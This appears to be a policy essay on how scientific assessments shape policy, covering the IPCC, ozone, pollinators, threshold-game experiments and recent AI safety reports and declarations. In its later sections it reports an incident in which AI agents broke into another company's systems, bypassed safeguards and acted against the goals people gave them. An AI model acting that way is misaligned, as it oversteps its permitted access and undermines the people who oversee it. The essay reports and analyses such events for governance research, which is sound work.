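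A single year's emissions can be misleading, as the latest figures show. Researchers expect fossil emissions to fall by 0.4% in 2026, the first annual fall since 2020, according to Gulf News' *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables* (2026). But in We Demain's *Émissions de CO₂* (2026), Pierre Friedlingstein, who coordinates the study, attributes about half the fall to the war in Iran and the crisis in the Middle East. The margin of error includes a rise of 0.6%.

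Global emissions are a poor test of the IPCC's influence. Its assessments were not enough to stop emissions growing, but nobody can observe what emissions would have been without the IPCC. Tracing one report's influence on one country's law is more informative.

### From the 1.5-degree report to British law

Governments at the Paris conference invited the IPCC to report on the effects of 1.5°C of warming and on how the world could stay within that limit. The report, published on 8 October 2018, concluded that net carbon dioxide emissions reached zero around 2050 in scenarios that kept warming to about 1.5°C.

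The Climate Change Act of 2008 required Britain to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 80% from 1990 levels by 2050, and created an independent Committee on Climate Change to advise the government. In October 2016 the committee recommended against setting a tougher target for the time being. On 15 October 2018, a week after the IPCC report, ministers asked it to reconsider. In May 2019 it recommended net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2050, drawing heavily on the IPCC's findings. It estimated the annual cost at 1 to 2% of national income by 2050, about what Parliament had accepted in 2008 for the weaker target.

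The finance minister, Philip Hammond, warned the prime minister, Theresa May, that net zero would cost more than a trillion pounds. She went ahead anyway, the House of Commons approved the new target without a vote, and it became law on 27 June 2019.

This is unusually good evidence that a government took up an assessment's findings, because the same committee gave different advice before and after the report, and the number in the law resembles the one in the assessment. But other things had changed too. Renewable power had become much cheaper. Schoolchildren went on strike over the climate in early 2019, and in April the protest group Extinction Rebellion blocked roads in London. May had already announced her resignation and perhaps wanted a legacy. The request for new advice was also not a reaction to the findings, since the energy minister had promised in April 2018 to make it once the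 IPCC had reported.

In 2017, before the report existed, Sweden passed a law requiring net zero by 2045, so a government could adopt a similar target without it. In Britain, the report probably influenced the content and timing of a law that some government would eventually have passed in some form. It would be harder to show how much this reduced British emissions, because they had been falling since the 1990s.

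### "Welcome" or "note"

Other governments treated the same report very differently. At the UN climate conference in Katowice, Poland, in December 2018, most countries wanted the conference to "welcome" it, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. Conference decisions require consensus, so for several days the text contained nothing on the matter.

Neither verb obliges anyone to cut emissions, but "welcoming" a report makes it easier for other governments to cite it later as common ground. The four governments, all large oil producers, evidently wanted to prevent that. The final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" without endorsing its findings, and invited countries to use the report.

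Like the bargaining over the UN Panel, the dispute is evidence against the most extreme sceptics. It also shows the limit of an assessment's influence. The objecting governments had attended the meeting that approved the report's summary two months earlier, but still did not support its conclusions in a negotiation. Britain could change its law in the meantime because it did not need their agreement.

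### Biodiversity: pollinators

IPBES completed its first assessment, on pollinators, in February 2016. The experts found that more than three-quarters of the main types of food crop depend at least partly on animals such as bees for pollination. They estimated that crops worth between $235 billion and $577 billion a year were directly at stake. Pesticides, disease, habitat loss and climate change threatened the animals.

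That December, at a UN biodiversity conference in Cancún, the Netherlands launched a coalition of about a dozen countries that promised to protect pollinators and develop national strategies. The coalition explicitly took the assessment as its starting point, and its membership has since more than doubled. The Dutch government published its own strategy in January 2018, and the European Commission started a pollinator initiative that June.

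These events are easy to trace to the assessment, but it may have done little to cause them. England had published a pollinator strategy in November 2014, the United States in May 2015 and Ireland later the same year. Governments were already worried about bees, partly because beekeepers had reported heavy losses since the mid-2000s. The assessment gave the coalition a common text, but many of the later strategies might have appeared without it.

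In April 2018 EU governments banned the outdoor use of three neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides. This was the most consequential European decision on pollinators, and it relied on a risk assessment that the European Food Safety Authority had published two months earlier. EU law allows a pesticide onto the market only if it meets safety standards, and the authority's conclusions are part of the approval procedure. IPBES had discussed the same insecticides two years before the ban, but no law required anyone to respond to its work.

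IPBES keeps a public database of its impacts, which lists laws, strategies and research programmes that people have linked to its assessments. The database is useful for finding cases to investigate but limited as evidence of influence, because people report successes and rarely report that a ministry read an assessment and did nothing. An external review of IPBES's first work programme, which governments received in 2019, was more critical and called for IPBES to strengthen the policy side of its work.

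Adopting a strategy also doesn't guarantee results. In 2020 the EU's Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU spends its money, found that the Commission's measures had not effectively protected wild pollinators. More broadly, the world fully met none of the 20 biodiversity targets that governments had set for 2020. IPBES's effect on what governments write is fairly well established, at least for pollinators, but any effect on the number of bees is not.

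### Studies of many cases

Four cases are too few to show which features of an assessment matter, so some researchers have compared larger numbers of environmental agreements. *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (2002), by Edward Miles, Arild Underdal and colleagues, covers fourteen international regimes (sets of rules and institutions for a particular problem). It classes the ozone regime as effective and the European air pollution convention as mixed. Helmut Breitmeier, Underdal and Oran Young (2011) combined these results with those from another database. They found that knowledge of the problem was one of several factors related to how well regimes worked, along with the distribution of power and the rules for making decisions.

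These studies fit the view that assessment helps, but they cannot confirm it. They measure how well people understood a problem, not whether an international panel had assessed it, and well-understood problems may simply be easier to solve. Experts also had to judge how effective each regime was. Someone who knows that the Montreal Protocol succeeded may remember the science behind it as better than it seemed at the time.

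Counting citations avoids some of that subjectivity but creates other problems. Lutz Bornmann, Robin Haunschild and Werner Marx (2016) searched policy documents for references to 191,276 publications on climate change. Only 1.2% of the publications were cited, partly because the database then covered few policy sources. If officials seldom cite individual papers, they must get their science in another form, possibly from assessments, but a citation count cannot show whether assessments are the source.

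### Why ozone went further

| | Link to a decision | Cost of the remedy | Who used the findings at home | Effect of joint assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ozone** | Treaty members review controls at least every four years and can tighten them for all | Low, and falling as companies found substitutes | Companies that had to replace CFCs | Large after 1987; moderate before |
| **Acid rain** | Negotiators used the model to set targets | High for some power companies, but the technology existed | Environment ministries; in West Germany, a public worried about forests | Clear on how countries shared the cuts; doubtful on the total |
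| **Climate** | No binding global link; in Britain, a statutory adviser | High in 1990, much lower by 2019 | National advisers, campaigners and courts | Traceable in British law; unclear in global emissions |
| **Pollinators** | Voluntary coalition and national strategies | Mixed; high for some farmers | Environment ministries and beekeepers | Visible in strategies; not shown in nature |

Linking an assessment to a body that has to make a decision seems to matter a great deal, but the link need not be international. Britain's Climate Change Act created one by having an independent committee turn global findings into advice for the government. The EU's pesticide law gave the food safety authority a similar role. A country that wants to use international assessments can therefore create the link in its own law, without waiting for a treaty or giving up any sovereignty.

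Affordable remedies are just as important, and they depend partly on assessment. CFC cuts looked ruinous in 1979 and manageable ten years later, because people who knew the equipment had examined CFC uses one at a time. Writing in Issues in Science and Technology in the early 2000s, Parson contrasted this with the IPCC's work on cutting emissions, which he considered too broad and too short of industrial expertise to help anyone in practice. He may have expected too much of a better procedure. Fossil fuels had far more uses than CFCs, and solar power became cheap without an equivalent of the ozone panel. Even so, he was right that governments need a credible estimate of what they can do about a danger and what it would cost, and a survey of dangers cannot give them that.

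Domestic users explain some of the differences that the other two factors do not. West Germany had known about its exported sulphur for years and had the technology to remove it, but acted only when voters feared for their own forests. In the ozone case, the users were companies, which took part because they expected regulation.

Governments set up the decision body for ozone after they had agreed to cut CFCs by half. Their existing willingness to act may therefore explain part of its success, so the body can't be treated as an independent cause. Parson offers a partial check on this. Some working groups under the same treaty, using the same procedures, dealt with industries that believed they could still block further controls. Those groups failed to attract serious experts, and their reports were technically weaker and easier to challenge.

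## Does better knowledge of a danger make states cooperate?

Comparing the outcomes for CFCs and carbon dioxide cannot isolate the effect of knowledge, because the two problems differed in so many other ways. Game-theoretic models can isolate it, although they leave out almost everything else. In these models, better knowledge can make a hopeless negotiation easy, change nothing, or even break up an agreement.

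### Ten states and a threshold

In an example with illustrative numbers, ten identical states will each lose 20 in a disaster unless their joint effort reaches a threshold. A state loses 1 for each unit of effort it makes. Effort could mean cutting emissions or testing a product for longer before release.

Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 100. If each of the ten states contributes 10, none has a reason to stop, because a state that withdrew would save 10 and lose 20. But it is also stable for no state to contribute, because a single state would then have to contribute 100 to avoid a loss of 20. Economists call this a coordination game. All the states prefer the outcome in which they contribute, but each needs to trust the others to do their share. Talks, pledges and a shared scientific report can help build that trust.

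Suppose the threshold could lie anywhere from 50 to 150, with every value equally likely. Once total contributions reach 50, each further unit lowers the probability of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction is worth 0.2 (1% of 20) to the state that contributes the unit, but the unit costs that state 1. Whatever the others do, each state therefore holds back, and the disaster happens. Yet the same unit would be worth 2 to the ten states together. If they all contributed 15, they would remove the danger, and each would end up 5 better off than after a disaster. This is a prisoners' dilemma, because each state does best by holding back, but they all end up worse off than if they had all contributed.

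The value of a unit of effort to the state that pays for it is 20 divided by the width of the range. This covers the cost only if the range is no wider than 20, for example from 90 to 110.

| Where the threshold may lie | Value of one more unit to the state that pays | Value to all ten states | What each state's own interest supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 to 150** | 0.2 | 2 | Nothing |
| **75 to 125** | 0.4 | 4 | Nothing |
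| **88 to 112** | 0.83 | 8.3 | Nothing |
| **95 to 105** | 2 | 20 | 10.5 each, or nothing |
| **Exactly 100** | 20, for the unit that reaches the threshold | 200 | 10 each, or nothing |

Halving the range from 100 to 50 would be a large scientific advance but would not change what any state does, whereas narrowing it from 24 to 10 could change their behavior substantially. A series of good assessments with no visible effect on policy is therefore weak evidence that the next one will have no effect. It is not a reason for optimism either, because governments rarely know how far they are from the point where their incentives change.

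More generally, contributing its share is in a state's own interest if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than X/(c − b), where X is the state's loss in a disaster, c is the cost of the most expensive unit it has to contribute, and b is any other benefit the state gets from contributing a unit (zero in the illustration). The number of states does not appear in this formula. If each state expected to lose 200 instead of 20, contributing its share would be in its own interest even if the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 150. An assessment could therefore change behaviour by convincing governments that a disaster would be much worse than they had thought, even if the threshold remained just as uncertain.

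### The Magdeburg experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), the economists Barrett and Dannenberg tested this theory on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The students played in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four conditions. Each student had €11 to spend on poker chips for a joint project, and could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and another ten at €1 each. Each chip bought earned every member of the group 5 cents. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15.

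Before buying, each student proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution. Everyone could see the proposals and pledges, but nobody had to keep to them. The instructions did not mention climate change.

In the first condition, the students knew that the group needed 150 chips and that failure would cost each of them €15. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anything from 100 to 200 chips, and in the fourth both were uncertain. A computerised spinning wheel determined the uncertain values after the students had bought their chips.

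When the students knew both the threshold and the loss, eight of the ten groups avoided the loss. The other two each failed because one student contributed much less than promised. All ten groups succeeded when only the loss was uncertain, but all twenty failed when the threshold was uncertain. Sixteen of those twenty had bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the other four had reduced its probability only to between 80% and 93%.

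The two kinds of uncertainty differ in what a single contribution can achieve. A student who doesn't know whether failure will cost €10 or €20 still knows that the group must reach 150 and that one missing contribution could make it fail. In a related theoretical paper, Barrett describes a known threshold as a case in which nature itself enforces the agreement. When the threshold is uncertain, any one chip will probably make no difference.

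Barrett and Dannenberg looked for the point at which cooperation fails (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, 2014). They tested new groups of students with three narrower ranges and compared them with the earlier groups. By the formula, cooperation with these payoffs should collapse once the range is wider than 15/(1 − 0.05), or about 15.8 chips.

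| Threshold (chips) | Loss per student | Average chips per group | Groups that removed the risk | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **150** | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| **150** | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| **145 to 155** | €15 | 154 | 4 of 10; the rest had a 30% to 80% chance of escaping | 80% |
| **140 to 160** | €15 | 117 | None | 55% |
| **135 to 165** | €15 | 113 | None | 46% |
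| **100 to 200** | €15 | 77 | None | 18% |
| **100 to 200** | €10 to €20 | 80 | None | 25% |

Cooperation collapsed where the theory predicted. When the range of possible thresholds grew from 10 chips to 20, the average contribution fell by almost a quarter, and no group reached even the lowest possible threshold, though the best group missed it by only one chip.

Promises also became less reliable. In the widest range, with a loss of €15, groups pledged about 158 chips on average and bought 77. Many students later said they had used their proposals and pledges to encourage others to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg compared this to the 2009 climate talks, where governments endorsed a 2°C limit and then pledged cuts too small to meet it. An ambitious joint declaration after a worrying report may therefore be a poor guide to what governments will do.

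The theory predicted that students facing an uncertain threshold would buy nothing, but more than a third bought exactly the ten cheap chips. States might likewise adopt inexpensive safety measures, such as reporting accidents, long before they know enough to agree on expensive ones.

These experiments are good evidence for the mechanism but weaker evidence of how governments behave. The students played for small sums, and only once for real money. States negotiate for decades, answer to voters and can punish each other. The students also knew the exact range of possible values and the probability of each, whereas governments often disagree about both, which could make cooperation even harder.

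According to Climate Central, Barrett thinks uncertainty about the climate threshold would have to fall almost to zero for countries to cooperate, and that it never will. Better monitoring might warn of an approaching threshold, but Barrett and Dannenberg point out that such signals can be wrong or arrive when little can be done. They would rather use treaties to change countries' incentives, which can be done without knowing exactly where a threshold lies. The Montreal Protocol, for example, made staying outside it expensive by restricting trade with countries that didn't join. Another treaty reduced oil pollution by setting technical standards for tankers, which became more attractive to each country as more countries adopted them.

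### When knowledge breaks up an agreement

Better knowledge can do harm as well as fail to help when it shows governments who will gain from cooperating and who will lose. Suppose two states can carry out a joint project if each pays 3. Each expects a benefit of 5, so both sign. If they learn before signing that one of them will get 10 and the other nothing, the state that gets nothing will refuse to pay. They will then not agree to the project, even though it would still produce 10 for a total cost of 6.

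Na and Shin (1998), in *International Environmental Agreements under Uncertainty*, found that better knowledge can reduce cooperation in a model with three countries. Before the countries know how each will fare, they are in the same position, and all three join an agreement. Once they know, an agreement among all three is never stable, and either two cooperate or none do. Na and Shin concluded that governments should negotiate early, and that better scientific information may make society worse off.

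Kolstad (2003), in *Uncertainty in Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, traces the idea that uncertainty can help states cooperate to the "veil of uncertainty", the argument that people choose fairer rules when they don't know how the rules will affect them. The political scientist Oran Young applied this argument to environmental treaties. Kolstad contrasts him with the economist Richard Cooper, who studied the history of agreements against infectious diseases and concluded that governments cooperated only after they had largely resolved their uncertainty.

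Cooper and Young can both be right, because Cooper was interested in whether governments know that a measure such as quarantine works, and Young in whether they know who benefits from it. An assessment should help cooperation most if it settles whether a measure works without raising the question of who benefits.

Learning can also do harm when it affects every country in the same way. *Learning and international environmental agreements* (Kolstad and Ulph, 2008), which builds on Kolstad's 2007 work, models countries that are equally harmed by pollution but don't know how harmful it is. Each country either pollutes or stops completely. A country stays in the agreement only if the other members would give up cutting pollution without it, so the agreement is never larger than it needs to be to make cutting pollution worthwhile for its members. When pollution is more harmful, fewer members are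 needed.

An example with twenty countries shows the result. Each country gains 1 by polluting, and each polluter harms every country by either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability:

- If the countries learn that the harm is 0.1, ten join, and the world's net loss is 10.
- If they learn that it is 0.5, only two join, and the net loss is 162.
- If they have to decide without knowing, they act on the average harm of 0.3. Four join, and the expected net loss is 80.

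With learning, the agreement has six members on average instead of four, but the average loss rises from 80 to 86. The number of countries that sign an agreement can therefore be a misleading measure of its success.

This result depends heavily on the all-or-nothing choice. *The Role of Uncertainty and Learning for the Success of International Climate Agreements* (Finus and Pintassilgo, 2009) models countries that can choose how much to cut emissions. In this model, learning about a harm they all share makes countries better off, but learning who benefits can still damage cooperation. With at least four countries, only the two with the most to gain then stay in the agreement, compared with three when nobody learns anything.

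But payments between states can prevent this damage. In the two-state example, the winner could pay the loser 5, leaving each with a gain of 2. Finus and Pintassilgo found that with suitable payments and at least nine countries, learning leads to larger agreements than ignorance does, because there is more to gain when countries differ. They regard harmful learning as the exception. *Uncertainty and climate treaties* (Dellink and Finus, 2012) used a more realistic climate model that allowed such payments, and also reached much more positive conclusions about learning. Even without payments, the original result may be fragile. Fujita's *The Effects of Learning on the Existence of Stable International Environmental Agreements* extended Na and Shin's model to any number of countries and found that it made little difference whether they negotiated before or after learning.

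The case for keeping governments ignorant is therefore weak. But the models help explain why governments fight over particular kinds of finding. In Berlin, for example, delegates removed figures on emissions by income group from the IPCC summary. Unlike a statement that the world is warming, which affects everyone, a table of who emits most suggests who should pay.

Governments already know that limits on the most advanced AI systems would mainly affect the United States and China, which have most of the computing power, and no panel can hide that from them. They know less about which countries would suffer most from a serious AI accident or a wave of AI-assisted attacks. A report that compared countries' vulnerability might persuade the most exposed to cooperate and the least exposed to wait. That possibility is a weak reason to withhold such comparisons, though it may justify combining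 them with offers of help.

### What AI assessments can narrow

The Safety Report and the UN Panel can tell governments much more about what AI systems do now than about what they will do in the next few years. Even for current systems, tests before release can miss dangerous capabilities. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will plateau by 2030, or that it will accelerate dramatically.

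Both bodies can reduce uncertainty about damage. Bengio and colleagues find that the use of AI for fraud, blackmail and sexual images is well documented, but systematic data on how common and severe these harms are is limited. Better figures would help police forces and regulators decide what to do at home. The Magdeburg results suggest that more precise figures on damage would matter less for a joint effort to avoid a catastrophe, unless they greatly changed how much governments expected to lose.

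It is much harder to narrow down where any threshold lies. Bengio and colleagues set out three conditions for loss of control but do not specify how capable a system would have to be. There may not even be a single threshold. A system that is harmless behind a company's safeguards could become dangerous if stolen, and a new safeguard could make a more capable system safer than an older, less capable one. More research might therefore widen the range that experts consider possible, as it did for the flow of water at Yucca Mountain.

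Clear evidence may also come too late to act on, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns. Barrett and Dannenberg had the same worry about early warnings of climate thresholds. In the models, countries learn the truth while they can still act on it, but the clearest evidence that an AI capability is dangerous might be the accident that governments wanted to prevent.

Governments could instead set a threshold themselves, such as a test score above which developers must add safeguards before release. This would give them a common target, as the known threshold of 150 chips did for the students. But Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to set their threshold because a political one would not be credible. Crossing a political threshold would not automatically bring disaster, so other states would have to detect the breach and punish it, which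 neither AI panel can do for them.

### Where the model does not fit AI

In the threshold model, every unit of effort counts equally, so one state can make up for another's shortfall. Some AI dangers probably don't work like that. If a single badly controlled system could cause a disaster, extra caution in nine countries would not make up for recklessness in a tenth.

Suppose each of ten states would lose 10 units by holding back a dangerous AI system and 20 units in a disaster. If the other nine hold back, the tenth will do the same only if it thinks the chance that going ahead would cause a disaster is above 50%. If going ahead alone also brings an advantage worth 5 units, because the first state to have the system gains markets or military power, the required probability rises to 75%. With the same advantage but a disaster that would cause each state to lose 200 units, it falls to 7.5%.

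In this version, governments need to know how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be, rather than where a threshold lies. A credible estimate could change what they do, especially if the possible loss is very large. Neither AI assessment gives such an estimate for loss of control. Until one does, governments can assume a low probability if they want the advantage, or a high one if they fear the disaster, without contradicting the scientists.

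Rivalry between the two leading countries reduces the advantage of having so few. Two governments can negotiate more easily than ten and watch each other more closely, but each of these two has more to fear from holding back alone because the other is its main rival. Most other states have no advanced systems to hold back. Better knowledge can still lead them to protect themselves or put pressure on the two leaders, but they cannot make up for the leaders' failure to hold back.

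The models also treat each state as a single decision-maker that controls its own effort. But private companies do most AI work, and most of their safety measures remain voluntary. A company that releases a system early may earn most of the profit while bearing only a small part of any national loss, so it can have good reasons to take a risk that its government would reject. To keep a promise to another state, the government would then have to regulate the company first. An assessment of which safeguards work might be more useful for writing such regulation than a more precise estimate of the danger.

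Even with a perfect estimate of the danger, each government would still need to know what its rivals are doing. A state holds back only if it believes the others are holding back too. If it suspects that one of them has a secret project, a frightening report could make it speed up its own work, particularly if it thinks its own scientists would be more careful. Better knowledge of the danger is therefore most likely to produce cooperation when governments can also check each other's conduct, but states have been much less willing to share the work of checking than the work of scientific assessment.

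## What the AI assessments have changed so far

The two AI assessments have had little time to influence anyone. Governments have had a full edition of the Safety Report since January 2025 and a report from the UN Panel only since July 2026. For comparison, Britain took more than eight months to legislate in response to the IPCC's 1.5-degree report, even with a statutory committee ready to advise on it. As of late November 2026, the clearest example of a government using either assessment was in California, where state advisers used the Safety Report before legislators passed a law on advanced AI. There is no clear example yet of a binding rule that exists because of either assessment.

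### California's law

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, undergo audits and report accidents. He said such rules had to rest on empirical evidence and science, and asked a group of researchers for advice.

The group's final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, cites the Safety Report and adopts its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Rishi Bommasani, who wants the NeurIPS conference to form a scientific consensus on AI policy, helped write both reports.

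Three weeks later State Senator Scott Wiener amended SB 53, a new bill that until then had mainly protected whistleblowers and planned a public computing cluster. The amended bill also required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, much as the researchers had advised. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. Companies that break the law face fines of up to $1 million per violation.

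This change between drafts is good evidence that the state's own report influenced the bill. The Safety Report makes no recommendations, so the new duties cannot have come directly from it. SB 1047 had also contained similar, mostly stricter duties, and Wiener introduced that bill in February 2024, three months before the interim Safety Report came out. California would therefore probably have passed much the same law without the international assessment.

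The Safety Report mostly saved the Californian researchers work, because they could start from a recent survey of the evidence instead of compiling their own. The effect was modest, but the way it came about is promising. As in British climate policy, a domestic group that its government listened to turned international findings into advice that legislators could use.

### The European Code of Practice

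The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks" from the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to examine four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

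The Safety Report covers all four, but so did much other work at the time. The preamble to the AI Act, whose text negotiators had settled before the interim Safety Report came out, already mentioned such weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and problems of human control. The Act also provided for a code, so Europe would have had one without the report.

The closest link between the two documents is that some of the same people wrote them. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group that drafted the Code's technical safety measures, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the 2025 Safety Report, was one of his vice-chairs. Peter Haas's theory of expert networks predicts this kind of influence. But Bengio and Privitera would have brought the same knowledge to Brussels if nobody had published the report, so it is hard to say how much the assessment itself added.

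### Summits and ministries

The Paris summit of February 2025 began less than two weeks after the first edition came out. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement that praised the earlier meetings at Bletchley and Seoul and noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there. It contained no new safety commitment. Britain and the United States refused to sign. Vice-President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety. The statement contains no evidence that the report changed any government's position in those two weeks.

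A year later, at the summit in India, Bengio discussed the second edition with Singapore's minister Josephine Teo and Adam Beaumont, director of the UK AI Security Institute, according to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026). Such a session shows that senior officials knew about the report, but not that they used it in a decision.

In 2025 researchers from several countries met in Singapore, with government support, and agreed on priorities for AI safety research. The Singapore Consensus, the text they produced, explicitly builds on the first edition of the Safety Report. It may influence what funders pay for, but it is an agreement among researchers and does not bind any government.

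Australia nominated an adviser to the report and publicises its findings. Its Department of Industry concludes from the uncertainty about AI's future that developers and policymakers need to adopt "appropriate risk management practices", a conclusion the scientists had avoided. But the department's page does not connect this to any rule or budget.

Interest in China is more surprising, because China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, share few official channels. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an influential foreign policy think tank, cited the Safety Report in an essay on how the two countries could coexist, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. The essay treats AI as an area where they need strategic stability. The think tank doesn't make policy, but Chinese policymakers may read its work, and a report by named international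 scientists is probably easier to cite in Beijing than an American government document.

### What came out of Geneva

The UN Panel's co-chairs presented its Preliminary Report to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The outcome was a non-binding summary by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting.

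According to CADE, the summary stresses that countries need both access to AI and the capacity to develop, shape and govern it. This closely matches the Panel's report, which found that the gap between countries depends on their ability to influence the technology as well as to use it. But developing countries had made much the same point before the Panel began writing.

The consultations before the meeting support the same conclusion. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments and other groups sent in more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first. The main themes had therefore already been raised when the Panel published its report, five days before the Dialogue. A better test would be to ask governments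 for the same ranking before the next Dialogue, in May 2027. If they rank safety higher than they did before, the Panel's report may have contributed.

Some evidence suggests the assessments have influenced how people discuss the risks. Tanner and colleagues describe an expert discussion held on 23 July. Participants thought that views of AI risk were converging across international forums, partly because of the two reports. They also said the Panel's report had given the UN a diagnosis that covered safety and security as well as capacity-building. The participants were anonymous and already interested in AI governance, so they may have overestimated how many officials shared their view.

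Critics of the Dialogue doubt that governments mainly need more evidence. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argue that researchers and campaigners had documented many of the harms long before the Geneva meeting, and that the UN lacks the authority to turn discussion into enforceable commitments. They want the Dialogue to separate well-documented harms from open questions, and to demand disclosures and clear limits for the documented harms. The Panel's list of evidence gaps could help separate the two, though governments would still have to choose the limits.

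It is also easy to credit the Panel with measures that came before it. In mid-June, G7 leaders promised action on AI and children, including measures against AI-generated sexual abuse material. Two weeks later, the Panel published its estimate of how many children had appeared in sexualised deepfakes.

### A brief and a declaration on the same day

The UN Panel's first thematic brief, released on 21 September 2026, was about the summer incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. After the July report, the Panel had been planning briefs on the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work, so the incident seems to have changed its programme. The Panel had not yet had much time to influence what others do.

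The brief took loss of control more seriously than the Safety Report had in February, when Bengio and colleagues found that AI systems lacked the capabilities to pose the risk. According to dpa-AFX, Bengio now said that the three conditions for it (a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it) had occurred together in a real system. This is an important change in the evidence, but the incident did not meet the Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

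On the same day Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. Leaders and ministers from 20 countries signed it, along with the president of the European Commission. They declared that AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control, and made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and enough access for independent evaluators.
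- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

The text does not oblige anyone to do these things. It also leaves the thresholds undefined, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out. But the third request goes well beyond assessment to inspection, which governments have usually resisted. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear facilities.

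### The incident, the warnings or the brief?

The signatories' stated reasons for acting were that capable AI systems had recently bypassed safeguards and gained access to real-world systems, and that "leading scientists and executives" were warning that development could outpace society's ability to manage the risks. They mention neither the UN Panel nor the Safety Report.

The public explanations give most weight to the companies' concerns. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that the initiative responded to concerns from representatives of AI companies, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The Finnish president's office, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), cited recent warnings from researchers, experts and the heads of the biggest American AI companies, as well as António Guterres's description of runaway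 AI as one of three existential threats to humanity.

Warnings from inside the industry had been growing for weeks. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Politicians may have taken these warnings more seriously than a scientific report because the people giving them seemed to be arguing against their own commercial interests.

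The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of the incident, because the employees' statement came out after the attack and both were in the news at once. Either alone might have been enough to produce a declaration. But the declaration's most concrete sentence came from the incident, and fewer leaders would probably have signed if the incident hadn't happened.

The brief can hardly have caused the declaration, which appeared on the same day and which governments must have agreed on beforehand. The Panel's July report could have influenced it. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* reports that Guterres pointed to the Panel as a source of evidence five days before the launch. The "leading scientists" may also include Bengio. Some of the requests, such as better access for evaluators, fit problems that both assessments describe.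 But many others had proposed the same remedies, so the declaration would most likely have been much the same without either assessment.

The brief had more chance to influence the governments that joined later. Thirty-two states had signed by November, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Officials in the states that joined later could have read the brief by then, but they had also had two more months of news and of lobbying by Finland and Norway.

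Speeches at the General Assembly offer a rough check on the assessments' influence. In Goldberg's interview, *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation on AI Safety*, the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said that 135 countries had mentioned AI in September 2026, up from close to 50 a year earlier. The first Safety Report had been public for almost eight months by September 2025, so it had not been enough to get AI into most leaders' speeches. The rise came in a year with a dramatic incident, public alarm from company leaders and a new UN Panel. It is unclear from the count how much each contributed, but the incident and the alarm were much harder for a head of government to miss.

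Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, was among the campaigners who thought the leaders had drawn the wrong lesson from the incident. He said politicians were losing control of the companies rather than of the technology, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He argued that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already enforce existing laws, including those against hacking. If he is right, giving prosecutors evidence about this case is more important than giving governments another general assessment.

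### From Paris to Bridgetown

Two more international texts followed in November. On the 9th, governments, researchers and AI companies meeting in Paris promised to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). President Emmanuel Macron later said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He thought access to markets should depend on agreeing to its principles. If governments with large enough markets adopted this idea, companies would have a commercial reason to keep a voluntary promise.

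On 23 November the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. Gill said the summit arose from concern about incidents in which AI models had hacked into websites and acted against the goals people had given them. He didn't mention the Panel's reports in that explanation, even though he is the UN's own technology envoy.

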